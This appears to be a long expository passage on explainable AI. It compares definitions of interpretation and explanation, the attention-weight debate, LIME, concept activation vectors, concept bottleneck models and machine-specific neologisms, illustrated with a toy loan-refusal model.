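The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory from psychology. According to this theory, people store information both verbatim and as a "gist", a simple summary of what matters, and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful difference. Broniatowski gives the example of a model that predicts a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial. The explanation lists the model's coefficients and the patient's symptoms. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance.

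In this usage, the letter that Calderon and Reichart would call an explanation is closer to an interpretation, and explanations are mostly for technical staff. This has the advantage of making a lender ask what the applicant can do with the answer, but the danger is that the meaning comes from human background knowledge, which the model may not share. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a rejected rental applicant learns that the problem was having no rental history and that the remedy is to build one. This works because the model does use the length of the rental history. For the loan, the natural gist would be "The lender thinks your work is insecure", which is false, since the model only detects a word. An accurate gist would be that the refusal is weak evidence about the applicant's finances, and that she should ask for a person to read her statement.

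### Models that people can read

Some researchers apply the words "interpretable" and "explainable" to models instead of to answers. Broniatowski quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. She uses "explainable" when a second model is built afterwards to explain an opaque one. Calderon and Reichart report that this distinction is common in the explainable-AI literature.

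Rizzo and colleagues reject the label "intrinsically interpretable", arguing that models are explainable to different degrees, depending partly on who is reading. The applicant's trouble with a weight of 2.0 fits this view. But Rudin's distinction is still useful to someone choosing a model, because a second model can fail to match the one it is supposed to explain, a problem that using the model's own weights avoids.

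| Usage | "Interpretation" in the loan case | "Explanation" in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Any account of the refusal | The same |
| Montavon and colleagues | A typical refused statement: "lost" | The words in her statement that contributed |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Turning the weights into the rule about "lost" | Both the weights and the rule |
| Rizzo and colleagues | "A positive weight counts towards refusal" | "The word 'lost' counted most" |
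| Palacio and colleagues | What the description of the weights means | The description of the weights |
| Calderon and Reichart | Finding out that deleting "lost" reverses the decision | Finding it out and telling her |
| Broniatowski | What the refusal means for her | The sum that produced 0.5 |
| Rudin | A quality of the loan model, which people can read | A second model that imitates an opaque one |

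For a letter to an end user, the most practical vocabulary combines terms from Rizzo and colleagues with terms from Calderon and Reichart. Someone extracts evidence, gives it a meaning and communicates it to the user. Each step can fail separately. The lender might take the weights from an old version of the model, misread a plus sign, or get both right but send the applicant a letter full of logarithms she may not understand.

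### The dispute over attention weights

A well-known debate in NLP about *attention* shows why it helps to separate evidence from meaning. Attention is a component that determines how much each position in a text contributes to the model's summary of the whole. In the models under debate, an encoder first turns the token at each position t into a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state. The attention component then gives each position a positive weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often colored the words of a text by their weights and presented the picture, at least implicitly, as showing which words were responsible for the prediction.

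In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly studied the BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, so the hidden state at any position may carry information from every other word.

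They first ranked the words of each text by attention and compared the ranking with one based on gradients. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. For the BiLSTM, the average ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The BiLSTM's attention agreed about as weakly with the effect of deleting each word, from 0.05 to 0.44.

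Next they changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and often the prediction barely moved. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). With the original weights, which emphasized "waste", the model gave one film review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. It gave the same score with weights that emphasized "was". Jain and Wallace concluded that it would be misleading to say the model rated the review negative because of "waste".

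A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a text has three positions that would contribute scores of 2.0, 0 and 0 on their own, and the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted total is 1.6, but it falls to 0.2 if we swap the first and last weights. Now suppose the encoder has spread information from the first word across the whole text, so that the scores are 1.7, 1.6 and 1.6. The total is then 1.68 with the original weights and 1.61 with the swapped ones. The first word still matters a great deal, but the weight at its position no longer shows how much. Jain and Wallace suspected a similar cause, which would explain why the simpler encoder did better.

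There were exceptions. When the task was to recognize diabetes from hospital records, changing the weights did change the prediction for patients who had the disease. Jain and Wallace guess that a few words in those records are near-certain signs of diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would produce the replacements. They also argued that attention provides one of several possible explanations, so finding a different explanation doesn't refute the one from attention.

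They first trained models that had to weight every position equally, to check whether attention mattered. On one news-sorting task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets, since attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. They then retrained the ordinary model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the adversarial weights for that group less impressive.

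Their most original test gave the attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
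| The BiLSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| A trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, though the gain on the film sentences was tiny. This is good evidence that attention picks out words useful for the task, but weaker evidence that those words produced the BiLSTM's own prediction, because a particular model may not rely on a word even if it is informative.

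The adversaries were complete models, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. They trained many versions, some under more pressure to differ than others. On each of the four datasets, at least one version kept its F1 score within 0.01 of the original's, while the average distance between the two sets of weights was at least 0.4 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. These weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. The last row of the table uses weights from versions under more pressure to differ. On diabetes, that version's F1 score was only 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. Except on anemia, these weights were poor guides for the simple network. Still, part of the original criticism held up under a fairer test. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who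 wants one true, faithful account from attention.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Wiegreffe and Pinter used Jain and Wallace's datasets and settings and got similar scores, and neither side disputed the attention weights. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the two sides had the same evidence but interpreted it differently. Jain and Wallace tested the claim that a high weight marks a word as responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple-network test supports the weaker claim that a high weight marks a useful word.

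The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a definition they find in work by Rudin and others, then finding a rival explanation proves nothing. Researchers would instead need to test whether people find the explanation convincing, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that rival weights are a real problem if an explanation has to show how the whole model gets from input to output. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction might have several plausible explanations and that gradients are not the ground truth.

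So most of the disagreement was about meaning, but some of it was factual. For these datasets, experiments settled whether a single trained model could produce rival weights and whether a task needed attention at all.

The defence that attention is *an* explanation, one of several possible, is also less useful to an applicant than to a researcher. If one set of attention weights highlights "lost", another highlights "May", and the model produces the same refusal with either, an applicant who sees only the second set will draw the wrong conclusion about what to change.

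### Attention after 2019

Rizzo and colleagues write that research has disproved the idea that each attention weight shows how important its token is to the output. That is too sweeping, because the rankings agreed much better for Jain and Wallace's simple encoder. Later researchers mostly tried to improve the evidence or to test particular interpretations of it. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed repairs, such as making attention sparse, so that few words receive any weight, and accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, since a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. It also mentions a blunter response by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone worries about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure the importance of input words.

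By 2022 the literature was large enough for an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites work arguing that whether attention is an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that earlier formal arguments against attention are incorrect for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and argue that it plays a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

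Other methods combine attention with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and ignores negative gradients, so a large weight counts for little if changing it would hardly affect the output. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), such combinations generally perform better than attention alone.

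The dispute continues. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but it also checks whether the model's predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and points out that the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers. Its own experiments, on models that generate text, shift 16–24% of the attention and check whether the model's behavior changes in the predicted direction. This test requires the researcher to say beforehand what the weights are supposed to mean.

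## Words, examples and concepts as the units of an explanation

Both sides of the attention debate assigned numbers to the words of a text, but an explanation can use other units, such as past cases or facts about a person's employment. Calderon and Reichart say that an explanation must be in "understandable terms", where "terms" means the level of abstraction at which the explanation describes the system's *states*. A state is the data at any stage of processing, from the raw text through the numbers inside a network to the final decision.

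The loan model turns a statement into a decision, and an explanation can describe each at several levels of abstraction. It can quote the statement in full, reduce it to whether it contains "lost" and whether it contains "new", or describe it as an account of a short gap in employment. It can give the decision as a score of 0.5, a probability of 0.62 or a refusal. The right level depends on the reader. Calderon and Reichart note that a developer may understand a description of single neurons, the small computing units of a network, without any abstraction, but that such a description does not suit an end user.

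### Cognitive chunks

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. A chunk can be a raw feature, a derived one such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases, or a whole past case. They point out that one past case can hold far more information than one feature, so it is unclear whether people can handle as many cases as features. Chunks can also build on each other, as when an explanation defines a new term and then uses it.

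Defining new terms can slow readers down, even when it shortens an explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested this with if-then rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to response times, while each additional line added only about 1. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the researchers spelled out a concept inside a line than when they defined it separately and referred to it by name. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. The participants were online workers, mostly North American, and only 52 to 70 remained in each experiment after the researchers removed those who failed the practice questions. Still, the result suggests that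 a lender should write "losing a job" each time rather than coin a phrase like "adverse employment event" and refer back to it.

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, add a requirement about where the terms come from. They should belong to the domain knowledge related to the task, or to common knowledge, depending on the task. Their examples include:

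| Field | What the network works on | Understandable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Pixels | Patches of an image, or visual concepts such as colors, materials and objects |
| NLP | Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words | Words |
| Bioinformatics | Sequences | Motifs, which are short recurring patterns |

The entry for NLP is generous. Everybody knows the word "lost", but loan officers reason about income, debts and employment, and "lost" isn't one of their professional terms. Still, it is the only accurate name for what the loan model detects.

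### What the applicant might see

The same refusal looks quite different in different units:

| Unit | What someone computes | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scored words | How much each word contributed | "lost" +2.0, "new" −1.0, all others 0 |
| Highlight | A selection of words, such as those with the highest scores | Her statement with "lost" marked |
| Similar past case | The stored case closest to hers | Another applicant's statement and the decision on it |
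| Minimal edit | The smallest change that reverses the decision | Her statement with "left" instead of "lost", marked "approved" |
| If-then rule | A condition that settles the decision | "If a statement contains 'lost', refuse" |
| Named concept | The effect of a property that many wordings can express | "Your job loss counted against you" |

Past cases seem the most natural of these, but which cases count as close depends on the measure used. The loan model treats "I lost my umbrella but bought a new one" as identical to the applicant's statement, because both contain "lost" and "new". Showing her that case would be accurate, but it would baffle her. If the lender searched by ordinary meaning instead, it might find a person who wrote "I was laid off in May but started a new job in June", whom the model approved.

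Minimal edits have a different weakness, because a single edit leaves a lot of room for speculation about why it worked. Changing "lost" to "left" gets the applicant the loan, but she could easily conclude that the lender prefers people who resign to people who lose their jobs. Calderon and Reichart describe such edits as letting people speculate about why the model predicted one outcome over another.

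Zhang and colleagues rank types of explanation by how explicit they are, with rules at the top, scored features lower down and examples at the bottom. They consider anything less explicit than a rule incomplete, strictly speaking, because the reader has to supply the rest. The loan example supports this ranking, since the rule about "lost" is the only entry in the table from which the applicant could learn what happens to people who lose umbrellas. However, a large network may have no rule that short.

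### How LIME gets from features to words

A network calculates with embeddings, which mean nothing to an applicant, so an explanation in words has to connect the words to the embeddings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for doing this, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME keeps two versions of each text. The model uses x, while x′ is a list of ones and zeros that records only which words are present. The applicant's statement contains 12 different words ("in" occurs twice), so its x′ is a list of 12 ones.

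LIME then imitates the model near this one text, without looking inside it:

1. **Sampling.** LIME keeps a random selection of the words and deletes the rest, many times over. One sample might be "lost job May new" and another "I my in but a".
2. **Labeling.** It runs each shortened text z through the model f and records the output f(z). These two samples get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38.
3. **Weighting.** Samples that resemble the original count for more. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/s²), where D is the distance between the sample and the original, and s controls how fast the weight falls. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. With s = 0.5, a sample that keeps 9 of the 12 words gets a weight of 0.93, and one that keeps 3 gets 0.37.
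4. **Fitting.** LIME looks for a simple formula g that reproduces the recorded outputs. It gives each word one weight and adds up the weights of the words present.

In general terms, LIME chooses the g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the model near the text, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For the simple formula in step 4, L is the weighted squared error,

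L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

and z′ is the sample's list of ones and zeros. Ω sets a hard limit of K words with nonzero weights. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and then calculates their weights by ordinary least squares.

If we set K to 2 and let g have a starting value, the result for the loan model is

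probability of refusal = 0.38 + 0.44 (if "lost" is present) − 0.20 (if "new" is present)

This gives 0.62 for the applicant. It also matches the model's other three possible results, but only because the four scores happen to be symmetrical around zero. For most models, a straight-line formula would miss the curve of the logistic function. The answer is easier to read than the model's own weights, because a reader can understand "The word 'lost' added 44 percentage points to your probability of refusal" without knowing about logarithms.

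LIME can show that a model is bad even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

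LIME can report only what the readable version of an input can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches, and no list of patches can express that the whole picture is brownish. Similarly, a list of which words are present can't show that a model responds to word order. LIME may also be unable to give a faithful explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, although it can estimate how well the simple model g fits and show that estimate to the user.

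Random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that sampling can make the explanation statistically uncertain. A computer could avoid sampling by trying all 4,095 non-empty selections of the applicant's 12 words, but a 300-word statement has far too many selections to try.

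### "Lost", "laid off" and the umbrella

Everything LIME can tell the applicant is about words in her statement, and she may not find a word much of a reason. She would probably find it easier to accept "because you had been out of work", as in the lender's false letter. Being out of work is a *concept*, a property that a person would name and that many wordings can express. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, say that concepts match how people think and make long texts easier to explain. But the loan model doesn't use this one:

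| Statement | Out of work? | Contains "lost"? | Probability of refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I lost my job in May but started a new one in June" | yes | yes | 0.62 | refuse |
| "I was laid off in May but started a new job in June" | yes | no | 0.18 | approve |
| "I lost my umbrella in May" | not mentioned | yes | 0.82 | refuse |

The concept of being out of work covers the first two statements, but the model groups the first with the last because both contain the word "lost". The explanation "because you had been out of work" is therefore false, though it is easy to follow. The true explanation is "because of the word 'lost'", which sounds strange to a person.

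The strangeness is useful, however, because it comes from the model. The smoother explanation would hide it from the applicant and any loan officer who read the letter.

A large language model may well treat "lost my job" and "was laid off" alike. If it does, an explanation that cites the concept of being out of work could be true of the model. Researchers have developed several ways to find out whether a model uses a concept, or to make sure that it does.

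### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by examples. To study stripes in an image network, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. At some layer l, the network converts each photograph x into a list of numbers, its activations, written fₗ(x). The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier learns a flat boundary between the sets, and the *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

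Let h be the part of the network that turns the activations at this layer into the score for a class, such as "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for one input x, is

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(fₗ(x) + εv) − h(fₗ(x))] / ε = ∇h(fₗ(x)) · v

S(x) measures how fast the score rises as the activations move a tiny distance in the direction of the concept. If S(x) is positive, more "stripedness" would raise the network's "zebra" score for this photograph.

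Kim and colleagues mostly report a global figure, the fraction of a class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of photographs will produce a vector, so to rule out meaningless vectors they repeat the training with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if the fraction differs consistently from 0.5.

The loan model shows that an analyst can still mistake the effect of a word for the effect of a concept. Its two word detectors form a layer with activations a₁ for "lost" and a₂ for "new". The score is −0.5 + 2.0a₁ − 1.0a₂, so its gradient is (2.0, −1.0) for every statement. An analyst studying unemployment might collect statements from people who have been out of work. Some wrote "lost my job" and others "laid off", and "new" is as common among them as in the random statements. In this layer, the two sets differ only in how often "lost"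 appears, so the vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 2.0. The analyst reports that unemployment raises the score. Repeating the training gives the same vector, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. Statements about mislaid umbrellas and keys would also have given the vector (1, 0), and the analyst would have reported that carelessness raises the score.

### Concepts that depend on the examples

The explanation of a real network can also change with the examples used to define the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a single scene-recognition network twice, using two collections of labeled photographs. With one collection, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the other, they were plaything and road. Of 123 neurons labeled with both collections, 60 got very different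 labels, including one labeled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. For 32 concepts, the researchers also computed a concept activation vector from each collection. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Some researchers question whether networks use the concepts that explanations cite. In their tests, a toilet, a shower and a bathtub were each harder for a network to learn than "bathroom", the prediction they were supposed to explain. The attributes that people use to describe bird species were also generally harder to learn than the species themselves. This doesn't prove that such explanations are false, but it makes it doubtful that the network detects the objects first and then infers the room from them. The researchers advise defining concepts with data similar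 to the model's training data, and using only concepts that are easier to learn than the prediction.

An analyst may also fail to think of the right concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) use software to collect the examples. It cuts up images of one class and groups the pieces that a network treats as similar. The researchers want each group to be meaningful to people, coherent and important to the prediction. In one network, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. A person still has to name each group.

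### Building the concepts into the model

A lender who wants to say "because you had been out of work" truthfully could build a model that uses that concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a design with two parts,

prediction = f(g(x))

where g converts the input into a short list of named concepts and f makes the prediction from that list alone. A loan version of g might read a statement and output "recent job loss: yes; working now: yes". The developers need training examples with the concepts labeled, but afterwards the model predicts the concepts itself.

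Predicting through concepts need not reduce accuracy much. Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee x-rays through 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Their best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. In identifying 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model, which used 112 attributes, was wrong 19.9% of the time, and the ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time.

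An applicant benefits most from being able to dispute a concept. If g recorded the lost umbrella as a lost job, the letter would give "you recently lost your job" as the reason. The applicant could reply that she hadn't, and the loan officer could change that entry and run f again. In the knee example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct the model in the same way. Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes a concept inside the model and doesn't show what causes what in the world. Swelling, for example, may help to predict arthritis without causing it.

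A number labelled "recent job loss" may also contain other information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts at once can make the predictions worse, because other information has leaked into the numbers. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses corrections as a test, because changing the concepts should affect a model's predictions less if the model bypasses its bottleneck. A lender could run the same test before sending letters about job loss.

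### Changing a concept in the text

Nobody has to rebuild a model to test a *concept counterfactual*, a version of the text in which one concept is different. The effect of the change on a single prediction is

effect = f(changed text) − f(original text)

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to write the changed texts, either by replacing a concept's value or by removing the information about that concept.

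Removing the job loss from the applicant's statement also removes the word "lost", so the change in the prediction could be due to either the concept or the word. The edited statement might be "I started a new job in June", which has a probability of refusal of 0.18. The effect is 0.18 − 0.62 = −0.44, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the model penalizes unemployment. Removing the job loss from "I was laid off in May but started a new job in June" gives the same sentence, but the effect is zero. Separating the word's effect from the concept's also requires changing the word while keeping the concept, for example by writing "laid off".

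Another difficulty is deciding what else should change. If the applicant had never lost her job, she might not have needed a new one, and her statement might have been "I have had the same job all year". The probability is then 0.38 and the effect only −0.24. Toker and colleagues address this by specifying beforehand which concepts influence which others. In their model of job applications, gender affects the hiring result only through concepts such as education and work experience. They then have GPT-4o, a language model, write a text from a full list of concept values. To make the counterfactual, they change one value, update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same background material. They use the resulting effects as the correct answers for testing other methods.

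Toker and colleagues used these answers to check how often a method puts two concept changes in the right order of effect, where guessing would be right about half the time. Having a language model edit the text scored only 0.49 on average. The best method, which scored 0.74, finds an existing text that is similar but has the other value of the concept, using a network trained on the same task to judge similarity. An earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews had favored language-model edits. Toker and colleagues suspect this was because people had written its correct answers by hand, and language models are good at imitating how people edit. Their texts are synthetic and their causal assumptions are simplified, so the ranking could change again in real applications.

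### How many concepts a person can handle

A list of concepts can be long, even though concepts are meant to spare the reader a long list of words. Ramaswamy and colleagues show a prediction of "bedroom" that takes 37 concepts to explain, starting with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky. To find out how many concepts people can use, they recruited 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and a formula used the ticks to predict which of four scenes the model had chosen. A separate group saw 10 example photographs for each scene instead.

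| Explanation | Concepts present that people noticed | Time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants then saw how many of the model's predictions each length of explanation could account for, and chose the length they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 concepts is an upper limit for an explanation.

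That limit is a preference. Predictions were about equally accurate with 8 concepts and with 32, and nobody did the task with 64. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a strict limit and 8 as the most accurate number, although 8 was ahead by only about one percentage point and participants' scores varied by more than 20 points. Most of the paper's own explanations need no more than 8 concepts. There is stronger evidence that longer lists take more time and that people miss more of what is on them. An applicant reading a letter also has an easier task than these participants, because the lender can tell her which concepts applied to her.

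*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used software to find the concepts for text explanations. Most measures were best with 20 concepts, though only a little over half of those were clearly meaningful. With more than 20, the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart.

Leaving out minor concepts makes an explanation shorter. *ConSim* (2025) starts with as many as 500 concepts and shows only those whose importance is above a threshold. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) found that explanations from several methods for image models became only slightly more faithful, or even less faithful, as the methods used more concepts. A lender using one of those methods could not assume that listing more concepts would make its letter more accurate.

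## Model concepts that have no ordinary word

Software can group the inputs that a network treats alike, but somebody still has to name each group, and there may be no suitable name. Suppose the lender replaces its toy model with a large neural network that, though nobody designed it to, marks down statements that report a setback and name the month, such as "I lost my job in May" or "The car broke down in March". It does not mark down "I was laid off last spring". The applicant's statement fits the pattern, and the network rejects her application. The lender then has to decide what to tell her.

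The ordinary word nearest to the network's concept is "setback", but telling the applicant "We refused you because you reported a setback" would mislead her. She would expect the network to treat a man who was laid off last spring the same way, and it doesn't. The lender could describe the pattern at length, invent a word for it, or have another model translate the network's internal state into English.

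### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words, or *neologisms*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. Even where the two seem to share a concept, such as positive sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues expect close inspection to reveal differences.

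In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues use this as their first example of a machine-only concept, suggesting that AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of. That is possible, but one surprising move is weak evidence for it, because a program that searches through enough continuations can find a good move without any reusable idea behind it.

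Chess provides better evidence. Hewitt and colleagues describe a study by Schut, Kim and colleagues of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Earlier researchers had looked inside chess programs for counterparts of ideas that players already have, such as king safety, but this study looked for concepts that were new to people and that people could learn. Schut and colleagues developed methods for finding such concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. They successfully taught four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's classical chess.

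A concept can be foreign to people and still be learnable, at least by four of the world's best chess players. Hewitt and colleagues think champions had the best chance of learning AlphaZero's strategies. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner with help can do things just beyond what they can do alone. A loan applicant has no comparable background for learning a loan model's concepts, and nobody will teach them to her.

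New words are also supposed to protect researchers from their own expectations. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. The familiar label makes it easy to assume that the neuron detects what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write *sentiment* with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet. The loan network's pattern would likewise be "setback-M". The reminder might well help a developer, but the applicant would probably skip over the M and read "setback".

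The remaining argument is that a word for a machine concept should be neither too detailed nor too vague. Useful words leave out a lot of detail, but not all of it. No language has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table, because nobody could reuse it, and a word like "thing" fits so much that it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of models tend to err in the same two directions. A record of every calculation in a network is too detailed to help anyone understand it, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is too vague to let anyone predict or control its play.

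### Teaching a model a new word

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues add one more entry to this vocabulary and leave the rest of the model alone:

1. They give the new word *w* a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
2. They write prompts x that use *w* in an otherwise ordinary sentence. They pair each prompt with a response they want, y₁, and one they don't want, y₂.
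3. A training procedure adjusts the embedding of *w*, and nothing else, until the model favors the wanted responses.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the embedding E that minimizes the average of

L(x, y₁, y₂)

over all the examples, where the loss L falls as the model comes to prefer y₁ to y₂. The new word means whatever makes this loss small. Since every other number in the model stays the same, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain *w*.

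They tried this with three words on Gemma, a language model from Google. The first was for length. When the prompt asked Gemma to "ensure" that a response had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, none of its responses to the test questions had the right length. Many more did when a trained word replaced "ensure".

The second word was meant to make answers more varied. To produce the training examples, a stronger model answered each question several times, trying to give a different answer each time. In the test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within n guesses with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 guesses. Adding the trained word made its guesses more varied and raised that chance sharply.

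The third word, "good-M", stood for quality as Gemma judges it. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the training pairs. Asked for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for an "extremely not good-M" response, it refused to give a recipe, and Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores. On average, it scored "extremely good-M" responses 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good-M" responses 3.2. The gap is small, partly because Gemma strongly tends to give everything a 4.

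Only the third word conveys a concept from the machine to people, and they get only a set of sample responses. Someone still has to describe in ordinary language what the samples have in common. Using these words to explain a single prediction is also a problem, because the training ties a word to a behavior in prompts that contain the word. It doesn't show that the same concept was at work when the model answered some other prompt. Hewitt and colleagues concede that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model.

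### Are new words necessary?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts. They add that a single meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's response, for reasons nobody can follow. They are responding to the objection, one of several they address, that larger models may end up with human concepts on their own, since language models have already gone from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poems and code.

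The first half of this reply is stronger than the second. Being better at something doesn't require different concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone, and people easily understand what it is doing. But an applicant might well run into a loan model's odd reactions to single words, and the model doesn't have to be superhuman to have them. These reactions may not need names, though, because a developer who finds one would usually do better to remove it.

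Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe anything new by combining things they already know. Hewitt and colleagues agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but think the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

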